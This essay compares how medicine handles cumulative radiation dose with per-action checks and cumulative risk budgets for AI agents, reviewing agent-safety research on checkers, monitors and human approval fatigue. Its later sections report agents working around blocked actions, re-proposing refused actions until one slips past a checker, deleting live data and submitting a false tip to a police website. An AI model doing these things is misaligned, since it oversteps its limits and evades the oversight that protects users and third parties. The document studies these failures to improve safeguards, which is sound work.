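The difference is clearest in a set of short essays that Frush and colleagues published in 2025, based on a 2021 webinar in the Gilbert W. Beebe series on radiation and health. Jenia Vassileva of the IAEA writes that justification should rest mainly on the scan's own benefit and risk, but that the patient's prior radiation history would "additionally inform" the analysis. Ioannis Sechopoulos, a medical physicist at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, replies that past dose does not affect the decision at all. Sechopoulos chaired the group that wrote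 AAPM's answers for health professionals in 2021. He also has research agreements with scanner manufacturers, so there are commercial ties on both sides of the dispute.

### Arguments for tracking

Armin Ansari of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argues that patients have a right to know their doses. He regards dose as part of the health record, which patients need in order to choose between hospitals and hold them accountable. He accepts that most patients would not understand a number alone, and suggests printing a benchmark beside it, like the normal range on a blood test.

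Comparing a patient's dose with a typical one works fairly well for a single scan, because a hospital can show the usual dose for a patient of similar size. It works badly for a cumulative total, because there is no normal range to print. Ninety millisieverts may be reasonable for someone whose doctors have monitored a cancer for years but alarming for a healthy person with repeated panic attacks.

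Some governments already require hospitals to record the dose from each scan. *Computed tomography dose management practices and the adoption of automated dose monitoring* (2025) reports that California has required CT dose figures in patients' reports and records since 2012, after several overdose incidents, and that European Union rules have required exposure information since 2018. Compliance in Europe is inconsistent, and 27 of 41 Australian facilities in the survey did not routinely include dose in their CT reports. A patient's right to this information is compatible with the American statement, which restricts how doctors use past doses but does not require hospitals to withhold them.

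Cumulative records might also reveal care that has gone wrong. Thomas Dehn, NIA/Magellan's chief medical officer, listed what the company had noticed during its pilot programmes:

- young patients with kidney stones who had repeated scans because urologists had no clear guideline for follow-up
- patients whose complaints were psychosomatic, such as panic attacks
- hospital patients with standing orders for monitoring once or twice a day
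- radiology groups that routinely used injected dye, often doubling or tripling the dose

These observations were preliminary, and they came from a company that health plans pay to manage imaging, so it had a reason to look for excess. But they are plausible, and doctors who justify scans one at a time could easily miss such excess. Each scan for a kidney stone may look reasonable to a doctor who has never met the patient, even if the whole series shows that nobody is managing her illness.

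David Larson, a Stanford radiologist, replies that this is a problem of information management. He would give doctors better access to earlier imaging rather than to its dose. Anthem's programme shows that counting scans can identify many of the same patients without dose calculations.

Counting examinations does miss some high-dose patients. Most of those in Vilnius had too few examinations to trigger Anthem's rule. A dose total can draw attention to a department that scans patients two or three times in one examination when one scan would do. The remedy is to change how the department does that examination for everyone, rather than treat the flagged patients differently.

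Research is the least controversial reason for keeping records. Vassileva wants hospitals to link estimates of organ dose to health records so that researchers can study low-dose effects more reliably, especially in children. Martha Linet, an epidemiologist at the US National Cancer Institute, would prioritize newborns, children, adolescents and young adults who have repeated higher-dose procedures, such as CT scans and X-ray-guided heart examinations.

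AAPM does not object to tracking patients' doses for research. Sechopoulos would also keep detailed dose data for checking equipment and improving scan settings, but in databases separate from the record a doctor sees when ordering a scan. Researchers would have to link each dose to a later diagnosis, so the data could not be wholly anonymous, but they could do this without showing the referring doctor a running total of the patient's dose.

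### Arguments against tracking

The main objection is that showing doctors a patient's total dose encourages them to make the sunk-cost error. Larson warns that a tracking system would build this error into the health care infrastructure. Vassileva proposes training doctors and controlling access to the records in response. Training may not be enough, because even most radiologists in the American survey took past risk into account.

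However, withholding the total would not eliminate the error, because doctors can still guess that the dose was high from a long list of earlier scans or from what the patient tells them. The case against displaying the total is that a precise figure would probably make the error more common and easier to defend.

The totals are also unreliable. Sechopoulos asks how to combine the dose to the brain from a head CT with the whole-body dose from a radioactive tracer. Effective dose lets the two be added but is a poor guide to one patient's risk. According to AAPM, there is no common standard for calculating effective dose from a scanner's readings and no consensus on how accurate the result should be. Two hospitals could therefore report different totals for the same patient and the same scans.

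Vassileva acknowledges the uncertainty and favours better measures, such as organ doses or an effective dose calculated for the patient's own anatomy. These would help researchers, and would help doctors compare the risks of two future scans. But under the linear model, even a perfectly accurate total of past doses would be irrelevant to decisions about the next scan, because the risk that scan adds does not depend on earlier doses.

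Insurers and patients might misuse the totals too. Sechopoulos fears that insurers would cite dose to replace an expensive scan with a cheaper ultrasound, even when the ultrasound was less suitable. This is believable because one American company, NIA/Magellan, linked its dose threshold to the approval process. But the company offered the doctor a discussion, and the accounts of the American programmes contain no sign that an insurer refused a scan because of dose. An insurer that wants to save money can also find other reasons to refuse a scan.

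Patients who see their cumulative dose might become anxious or decline a CT scan that would help them. The IAEA and its co-signatories share this concern and ask doctors to explain the benefit of a scan whenever they discuss its dose. Neither side gives figures for how many patients refuse scans for this reason. Intermountain's patients could look up their cumulative doses online, so their responses could have supplied some evidence. The concern is reasonable, but its importance is unknown without such evidence.

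The last objection is cost, because a worldwide system would have to identify each patient reliably, make hospitals' data compatible, protect privacy and keep running for decades. Larson considers this barely feasible and would rather spend the money on helping hospitals reduce the dose of every scan. Ansari replies that the technology exists or could be developed, and that the United States already gives every Medicare patient a unique identifier and could do the same for everyone else.

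Neither estimates the cost. Much of the expense would come from connecting hospitals' records, which would also let doctors see images taken elsewhere, something both sides want. Once hospitals share images, adding the dose the scanner already recorded should cost relatively little. The objection is therefore strong against a separate network for dose, but much weaker against including dose in a shared imaging record.

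### Planning a whole series

Several measures are possible between capping each patient's dose and keeping no record of it. The least controversial in principle is to justify a foreseeable series of scans before it begins. Doctors can then decide how often to scan, which scans could use MRI or ultrasound instead, and what would make them stop. The IAEA statement prioritizes patients with longer life expectancies.

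Planning repeat imaging is difficult because guidelines mostly address one examination at a time. Participants at the IAEA's 2020 meeting found that appropriateness criteria for serial imaging were generally lacking. They also thought the benefit probably declines with repeated scans, although it is hard to measure. A doctor may therefore know that CT is the right first test for a complaint but have little guidance on whether to repeat it every three months or every six.

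In cancer care, doctors may not be able to change the imaging schedule. Frija and colleagues point out that oncologists use standard CT measurements to judge whether a tumour is responding, and that almost every new drug comes with its own imaging protocol.

To compare schedules, planners need the expected dose from each course of care. Eisenberg and colleagues, who made the sunk-cost argument about suspected appendicitis, use an example of 120 mSv over ten years. At ICRP's nominal risk of 5% per sievert, that dose adds a fatal cancer risk of about 0.6%, or 1 in 170. If replacing some CT scans with MRI could halve the dose, planners would have to decide whether avoiding a risk of about 1 in 330 was worth the extra cost and inconvenience.

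Estimating the dose a new patient will receive requires good records of earlier patients. If a hospital knows how much radiation its last 500 patients with Crohn's disease received over ten years, it can tell a new patient how much the usual imaging schedule involves and look for a better one. Dose tracking is useful here because it informs a decision about radiation the new patient has not yet received.

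### Alerts that prompt a review

An alert draws attention to a patient without forbidding a scan. *Notifications and alerts in patient dose values for computed tomography* (2022) explains that X-ray systems can issue alerts before, during or after a procedure, which helps staff improve their methods and avoid accidental exposures. An alert based on a patient's total dose over several procedures is different, and its value depends on how the recipient responds.

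Frija and colleagues suggest treating such an alert as a prompt to check whether doctors are applying the referral criteria properly. For a patient with repeated kidney stones, a reviewer might ask whether the scans have changed her treatment, whether ultrasound would be enough and whether one specialist should take charge of her care. The answers could help her doctors make a better decision about the next scan without treating her past dose as a reason to refuse it.

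NIA/Magellan's threshold of 50 mSv a year is also the most a radiation worker may receive in any one year, so a doctor could easily mistake it for a limit for patients. Frija and colleagues have the same worry about 100 mSv, but they still recommend giving referring doctors the patient's cumulative dose.

An alert is less likely to cause harm if it goes to a radiologist or an audit team after the scan. They can then review the whole course of care without delaying an urgent test, and the bedside doctor doesn't see a running total of the patient's dose. But this later review cannot stop an unnecessary scan that day.

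### Reference levels for recurrent exposure

Another approach is to compare hospitals by how much radiation their patients accumulate in a year. In *Optimisation of protection in the medical exposure of recurrent adult patients*, Brambilla, Berton and colleagues (2024) proposed the first such benchmark after studying nine similar Italian hospitals, which performed 442,278 CT examinations over three years.

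The share of patients who reached 100 mSv within one year ranged from 0.1% at one hospital to 5.1% at another, but the share who had repeated scans ranged only from 23% to 38%. This suggests that most of the difference came from the dose of each examination or from scanning a small group of patients many times, unless some hospitals treated much sicker patients.

The researchers calculated the benchmark in three steps:

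1. Each hospital adds up the CT dose that each of its patients received during the year.
2. It finds the 75th percentile of those totals, the dose that a quarter of its CT patients exceeded.
3. The organisers rank the hospitals' figures and take the 75th percentile of those as the reference level.

The result was 34 mSv. Like a diagnostic reference level, it applies to hospitals, not to individual patients. A hospital whose figure is 36 mSv should investigate why its patients accumulate more radiation than those at most comparable hospitals.

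The method has since produced lower levels elsewhere, as Brambilla and colleagues report in their 2026 study of 31 European facilities.

| Facilities surveyed | Average share of patients reaching 100 mSv in a year | Reference level |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in Italy | 2.0% | 34.0 mSv |
| 61 in Slovakia | 1.0% | 25.7 mSv |
| 31 in 18 European countries | 0.58% | 17.6 mSv |

Whether a hospital appears to have a problem depends heavily on which hospitals it is compared with. The highest figure in the 2026 study was 29.5 mSv, so the Italian benchmark would have flagged none of the 31 facilities, while the new one flags seven. The facilities volunteered and had strong quality programmes, so 17.6 mSv may be a demanding standard for ordinary hospitals.

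Two of these facilities are university hospitals with more than 500 beds. At one, no patient reached 100 mSv in three years, while at the other 8.6% did. Patients averaged 1.6 scans over that period at the first hospital and 2.2 at the second, a much smaller difference than the one in the share of high-dose patients. The researchers suspect differences in how the hospitals set up their scans, but they did not investigate the causes, and the second hospital may treat more complex illnesses.

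These benchmarks reflect how often a hospital scans the same person, which ordinary diagnostic reference levels do not show. But a hospital could improve its figure without helping anyone. Suppose 30 of its 100 CT patients receive more than 34 mSv in a year, which puts its 75th percentile above the Italian benchmark. If it gave 50 more people a 2 mSv head CT, only 30 of 150 patients, or 20%, would be above 34 mSv, and the hospital would meet the benchmark. The 30 patients would have received the same radiation as before, and if the extra scans were unnecessary, the hospital's care would be worse.

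A reference level for recurrent exposure is therefore most useful as a reason to review the underlying cases. It also fits well with the American objection, because cumulative dose serves as a measure of a hospital's practice, which the hospital can still change, while each patient's next scan is still decided on its merits.

### What referring doctors want

Doctors who order scans appear more open to outside control than the groups that issued the position statements. Yee's *Referring physicians consider radiation risk when ordering CT* describes a survey led by Madan Rehani of Massachusetts General Hospital, which covered 505 clinicians in 24 countries. Asked whether someone should regulate the number of CT examinations a patient has each year, 33% said yes, 36% said maybe and 28% said no. Among the four countries with the most respondents, opposition ranged from 14.6% in Hungary to 42.7%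 in South Korea. It was 34.5% in the United States.

Rehani, who had written about the Smart Card project since its early days, interprets the answers as support for a "yellow light" that would make doctors pause before ordering another scan. That is fair, but support for a fixed annual maximum is much less clear. Only a third gave a definite yes, and "regulate" could mean anything from a reminder to a ban.

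About 71% of the doctors surveyed said that information about earlier CT scans, including their dates, influenced their decisions, and 59% considered how many scans the patient had already had of the same body part. Only 27% said they relied solely on the medical reason for the scan. Considering past scans could be sensible if the doctor is looking for an answer in the earlier images, but it would be a sunk-cost error if the doctor is worrying about the accumulated dose.

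These answers are weak evidence that a yearly limit would help patients, since doctors can share a mistaken view of radiation risk. Only 58% said they understood that current guidelines do not limit how many CT scans a patient may have in a year.

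## Per-action approval and cumulative budgets for AI agents

In radiation protection, doses are added up over time for workers, while each exposure is judged separately for patients. Developers of AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as editing files, running commands, sending emails or making payments. A long task can take thousands of actions. Most are harmless, but one could delete a company's database or send a confidential file to the wrong person.

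In per-action approval, a person, a second AI model or a conventional program checks each proposed action and blocks any whose estimated chance of harm is above a threshold. With a cumulative budget, the developer fixes a total amount of risk for a task or a period and subtracts the estimated risk of each action. When too little is left, the agent must stop or do something safer.

### How a checker approves an action

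Two proposals from 2024 set out an ambitious form of per-action approval. In one, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that dangerous AI systems should come with a numerical safety guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. To produce it, a world model would predict what an action will do, a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would prove that the system meets the specification or put an upper limit on the chance that it will not. They proposed a research programme, not a working system, and acknowledged that accurate models of people or the economy would be hard to build.

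*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for checking an agent's actions when the true theory of the world is unknown. Suppose ten equally plausible theories fit the evidence. Nine predict that an action is harmless, and the tenth gives it a 5% chance of causing harm. The average risk is 0.5%, so a checker with a 1% threshold would approve the action if it used the average. The paper instead uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, which puts the risk at 5%, so the checker blocks the action.

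They prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step, however long the agent runs. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and started with a nonzero probability. It also assumes that the checker can calculate how plausible each theory is, which is rarely feasible for a realistic world.

The test was a game in which an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times. A reward that was too high caused an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games, the most cautious settings prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. Looser settings let the agent earn more but usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous options. Bengio and colleagues list this trade-off among the open problems, along with the possibility that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

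Later work uses checkers that are easier to build. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed agents in 328 simulated situations where earlier runs had gone wrong. The underlying language models recognised more than 98% of the dangers when asked about them in general terms, but usually took risky actions when doing the task themselves. The researchers then gave a second copy of the same model a short description of the situation and had it criticise each proposed action.

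| Eight models, average | Runs judged completely safe |
|---|---|
| Agent told only to do the task | 14% |
| Agent also given safety instructions | 45% |
| Agent with a separate checker | 69% |

The checker helped a lot, but almost a third of the runs still fell short. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and another language model judged the results, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The improvement is more useful as evidence that a model can catch mistakes in review even if it would make them when acting.

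In *CORA* (2026), a "Guardian" model gives each action proposed by a phone-operating agent a risk score from 0 to 1, and the agent carries out only actions that score at or below a calibrated threshold. This method controls the average rate at which harmful actions get through. If that rate is 1% per step, the agent will carry out about one harmful action every 100 steps, so a limit that looks strict for a single step may be loose for a whole task.

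### How small risks add up

Suppose each approved action has a chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. Over *n* actions:

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Harm is therefore more likely than not, even though every action met an approval threshold of 1 in 10,000.

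| Approved actions | Chance of at least one harm, if independent | Sum of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

The 63% chance of harm applies only if every action carries the maximum risk the threshold allows. If the average risk were 1 in a million, the chance of harm over 10,000 actions would be about 1%. If a checker records only "approved" or "blocked", its records cannot show which case applies.

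Real actions are seldom independent. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may make the same mistake all day. The last column of the table is useful because it does not require independence:

chance of at least one harm ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*

This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound. For 10,000 actions with a 1 in 10,000 risk each, the sum is 100%, so it sets no useful limit on the chance of any harm. The true chance could be nearly that high if the harms never coincided, or as low as 1 in 10,000 if a single hidden fault determined whether all the actions were harmful or none were. The expected number of harmful actions is one in both cases. To keep the chance of any harm below 1% regardless of how the risks are related, the developer would need an average risk per action of no more than 1 in a million.

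A checker can also avoid assuming independence by estimating each action's risk given everything that has happened so far. If that risk never exceeds *p*, the first formula gives an upper limit on the total. Bengio and colleagues' checker does this, but keeping the total low still requires a low threshold. In their game, even a checker given the true risks allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. They note that a 10% risk on each of 25 steps would make an explosion about 93% likely.

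Errors in the world model accumulate too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step. Even if a proof shows that the agent is safe according to the model, the guaranteed probability of safety in the real world over *n* steps is only (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, that is about 37%.

When a harm requires several successes in a particular order, how fast the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, in which an agent has failed all ten tests at each stage. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in use before a developer could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task was below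 1%. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The proof assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than in the tests, which the tests cannot establish.

### Dividing a fixed allowance of risk

Engineers who plan routes for aircraft and spacecraft managed accumulated risk long before language models could act as agents. Their method, risk allocation, divides a limit for the whole journey among its parts. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, explain it with a racing driver who may accept a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during a race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but almost none on a straight, so a good driver uses most of the allowance at the corners, whereas a uniform threshold would give corners and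 straights the same allowance.

Boole's inequality guarantees that the total risk stays within the limit as long as the shares add up to no more than the limit. This makes plans somewhat more cautious than necessary. If ten possible failures with equal shares of a 1% limit always happened together, the true risk would be only 0.1%. If they were independent, it would be just under 1%. Ono and colleagues tested their planner in simulations of a small personal aircraft and a cargo spacecraft approaching a space station. The planner models random disturbances with a bell curve, which fits turbulence better than it fits an agent's mistakes, such as misreading an email.

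*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies the same inequality to control systems that adjust the shares as they run. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) uses it to combine safety guarantees for different subsystems or time steps into one.

A planner can still exceed its total risk limit if it gets a new allowance every time it revises the plan. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. Taking either curve fast carries a 10% risk of a crash, taking it slowly carries none, and the limit for the whole track is 10%. The planner first plans to take the first curve fast and the second slowly, which meets the limit. If the car survives the first curve, the planner gets a new 10% allowance and takes the second curve fast as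 well. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, although each plan was within the limit when the planner made it.

Their solution is a budget that persists from one plan to the next:

1. The budget starts at a fixed amount.
2. After each action, the planner subtracts the risk of that action, including the risk of an emergency stop immediately afterwards.
3. The planner may add a small amount at each step, so that the permitted total grows with time.
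4. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle stops.

On the racetrack, the car would use its whole budget on the first curve and have to take the second slowly, even though getting through the first did not make the second more dangerous. The top-up in step 3 resembles the renewal of a radiation worker's allowance.

Huang and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the budget if the predictions of other vehicles' movements are accurate. With a limit of 1%, the vehicle crashed in 1.0% of 1,000 simulated trials at a junction. A planner that received a new allowance each time crashed in only 0.1%, because the junction had one dangerous moment and the planner was too cautious the rest of the time. In a harder simulation with a limit of one in a million, the vehicle never crashed in 1,000 trials, but that is too few to confirm such a low risk. The team also ran their planner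 on a real 12-tonne truck, with simulated vehicles as obstacles.

The method works only if stopping is safe, and it defines a stationary vehicle as safe. But a software agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

### Pricing each action against a reserve

Under a budget that limits only the probability of harm, a misspelt email and a deleted database count equally if both are classed as harm. *CENTRY* (2026) instead defines AI risk as the expected size of the harm over a stated period and sets a limit for each component of a system. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, also takes severity into account, borrowing from insurers' practice of setting money aside for possible losses.

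Before an agent acts, Chen's system compares the proposed action with a fixed safe alternative and calculates a "toll", a cautious estimate of the extra loss the action might cause. If the toll fits within the remaining reserve, the system allows the action and subtracts the toll from the reserve. Otherwise, it usually carries out the safe alternative. Suppose the reserve is 500 units and an agent proposes two deletions with tolls of 300 each. The first goes ahead and leaves 200, so the system only logs the second as a proposal.

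| Type of action | Safe alternative |
|---|---|
| Reading data, adding data, small payments | None needed; the action runs at no charge |
| Changing data in a way that can be reversed | Show the change without making it |
| Deleting data irreversibly | Log the proposal |
| Large payments | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| Commitments to outsiders | Refer the action to a person |

Fixed rules decide which type an action belongs to, so the agent cannot get a lower toll by describing it more favourably. The boundary between small and large payments also stays the same regardless of how much reserve is left. But small payments carry no toll, so a hundred refunds just under the boundary would apparently not reduce the reserve. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof that splitting up actions brings no advantage within one reserve, but a developer would be wise to count small payments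 separately too.

The amounts set aside are meant to cover the losses throughout a run, with a stated probability. The system divides the permitted chance of error among the steps, much as a route planner divides the permitted chance of a crash among the parts of a route. The amounts depend on estimates from past cases, so they may be too low when an agent does something new.

Chen tested the system on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks from a public benchmark. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457 units across settings, a 22-fold difference. A single budget for every kind of work would be far too tight for some tasks or far too loose for others. In a live test with three models and a real database, a small reserve prevented any actual loss. But with a small reserve, the system refuses most high-priced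 actions, so this result alone does not show that the prices were accurate.

### Judging a step in light of earlier ones

Some actions are dangerous only because of earlier actions. Sending an email is usually harmless, but it may leak a secret if the agent has just read a confidential file. A checker that looks only at the email can miss this, and a budget that adds up the separate risks may miss it too.

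Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the whole sequence of actions breaks a rule. In their example, an agent tries to send an outside service material based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains sensitive company information and a 25% chance that the second does. A checker that applies a 50% threshold to each message treats both as safe and allows the transfer.

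The chance that at least one contains such information is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The new method uses the highest possible value, so it blocks the transfer. This can be too cautious, because the true chance could be as low as 45% if the second message is sensitive only when the first is.

The calculation follows where information goes, unlike a simple running total. If the agent reads a sensitive file but uses nothing from it in the email, the file need not count toward the email's risk. The exact calculation quickly becomes too slow as the sequence grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation and prove that it never understates the risk. On benchmarks for agents that use command lines and other tools, the approximation balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

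The proof takes the error rates of the classifiers and other tools as given. An engineer estimates them by testing each tool on cases with known answers. With no failures in *N* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *N*, so supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often, an assumption that Solko-Breslin and colleagues do not test.

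*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses complete past runs to set a threshold for accepting a new one. The method works even when the steps within a run depend on each other in complicated ways, provided the past runs are a fair guide to the new one. The paper also proves that checking only the final answer is not enough. For example, an agent could expose private data and still return a correct report. *DreamGuard* (2026) works while the agent is running. Besides allowing or blocking an action, it can hold one when the evidence is uncertain or risk has built up over earlier steps.

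### What happens when people approve actions

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. The company worries that people who see so many requests stop reading them. The approval rate is consistent with that but is weak evidence for it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. A better test would be the share of harmful requests that users refuse, which the overall approval rate does not measure.

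Many users also stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

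### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal protects people only if the agent does not then reach the same result another way. Suppose a checker misses one harmful proposal in ten, and an agent answers each refusal with a new version of the same action. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Chen found that the three models in the live test proposed different numbers of further actions after a refusal, so the same checker may protect less well against a more persistent model.

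This also makes a stricter threshold hard to evaluate in advance. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checkers that end the task after a refusal from those that let the agent try again. Existing records can show where a stricter checker would have ended a task, but not what an agent would have tried next. In the paper's experiment, records of 7,200 runs were not enough to determine whether either of two checkers that allowed retries was acceptable, so the researchers had to restart the blocked runs from saved states and see what the agent did. The records also need to show when any harm occurred, since a checker that stops a run at step 50 cannot prevent harm done at step 20.

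In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

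Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal. The account gives no per-action rate for how often checks fail, but it does show that an agent may treat a blocked route as an obstacle to get around. A calculation that treats actions as independent would miss this. Under Chen's rules, the police tip would probably count as a commitment to an outsider, and a person would see it before it was sent if its toll exceeded the reserve.

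Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This removes a whole class of actions regardless of their estimated risk, so it is neither per-action approval nor a budget. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar response by another company, which separated its development databases from its live ones after a coding agent deleted live data.

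## When case-by-case approval suits AI actions better than a budget

Doctors can reasonably set aside a patient's past dose because of several facts about scans and about the people who approve them. Where the same facts hold for an AI agent's actions, a developer has good reason to check each action separately and set no fixed total. As conditions, they are:

1. The people who bear the risk also receive the benefit, and have agreed to the risk.
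2. The next action's risk does not depend on earlier actions.
3. The harm from a mistake is bounded, and people can recover from it.
4. The approver is competent, independent of the agent and unbiased.
5. Refusing a good action is costly.
6. Results arrive in time to correct errors in the approver's estimates.

The list of conditions is an inference from the medical argument, and none of the agent-safety papers cited below proposes it. Medicine itself does not meet every condition. A fatal cancer is irreversible, and a cancer that appears twenty years after a scan comes too late to correct the radiologist's estimate. Agents will also meet some conditions and fail others, and a budget fixes only some of those failures.

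### People who bear the risk

A programmer whose agent edits her own draft is much like a patient. She gets the benefit, knows the agent may break something, and loses an afternoon if it does. An agent that processes refunds for a shop puts customers at risk, and most of them never agreed to that. They are more like people who live near a nuclear plant. Dose limits protect those people from bearing harm for others' benefit.

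This is an argument for a different kind of limit from the usual agent budget. A dose limit applies to the total that reaches one person, while most proposed budgets apply to what one agent or company does. Fifty agents could each stay within budget and all make mistakes with the same customer's account. To protect customers as dose limits protect the public, the shop would have to keep a total for each customer.

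Consent can also fail in ways that neither system detects. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why she is busy. If the assistant offers different times when a meeting is a confidential job interview, its choices reveal something she never agreed to share, though every message looks proper. They prove that a checker cannot catch this if it examines only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Nine language models approved nearly all the individual actions in such cases, but flagged the problem when given two runs side by side. A risk budget would probably miss it too, because each message would use up almost none of the budget.

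### When earlier actions matter

Under the linear model, a patient's past dose does not change the risk of the next scan, but an agent's past mistakes help predict whether its next step will be wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, and found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for an older coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

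Some of this pattern must come from hard tasks, which produce mistakes throughout even if no mistake causes another. Either explanation is a reason for a checker to be cautious when deciding on the next action.

A budget is a poor way to act on that reason. An agent that has taken 500 correct steps may have used most of its budget, although its record is reassuring. An agent that misread its instructions at step 3 has used almost none, yet it is much more dangerous. The checker needs to know what went wrong earlier more than how much of the budget is gone, much as a radiologist needs a patient's old images more than the old dose.

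Checkers are not yet good at reading that history. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake ended without the agent ever detecting its first one. None of the six leading models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, located the first mistake in as many as a third of runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task did better.

A hidden fault can also link actions that look independent. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of two stages of a dangerous task. It passes both 0.01% of the time if the chances are independent, but a hundred times as often, or 1% of the time, if one hidden factor decides both.

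### Feedback and recovery

AI agents often get better feedback than medicine provides. A failed software test can expose a bad edit within a minute, and the programmer can restore the old file. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents tended to recover from mistakes they had not noticed, because error messages and tests revealed the mistakes. Agents operating a computer more often noticed the mistake but stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback.

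Refusing an agent's action, on the other hand, usually does less harm than refusing a patient's scan. If a checker blocks an agent from tidying old files, a person can do it tomorrow, but a patient with a clot in her lung cannot wait for a scan. For much routine office work, a cap would therefore do less harm than a dose limit would in a hospital.

### The approver

The medical system relies on a competent person to consider each request. For AI agents, that person is often the user, and the evidence on how well users do this is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professionals each worked with a coding agent and were asked to approve one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests.

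| Approver | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| People, early in a session | about 17% |
| People, after 50 or more requests | about 5% |
| People, overall | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's automated checker | 89% |

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made the automated checker the default. Still, the gap is too large for these two facts to explain fully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined, most often because users had switched on automatic approval, and sometimes because the prompt did not show what the command would do.

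Asking people to approve more actions may let more of the dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire and can't prove it, but Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated.

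Automated checkers do not tire, but they still make errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, and errors with a shared cause do not cancel out over a long run.

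Whoever approves an action is also only partly independent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve. But the checker is itself a Claude model and may share some of the agent's blind spots. A human user is not fully independent either, because she wants the job finished, much as a clinic that earns money from scans wants to perform them.

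### A hospital network and an exhausted budget

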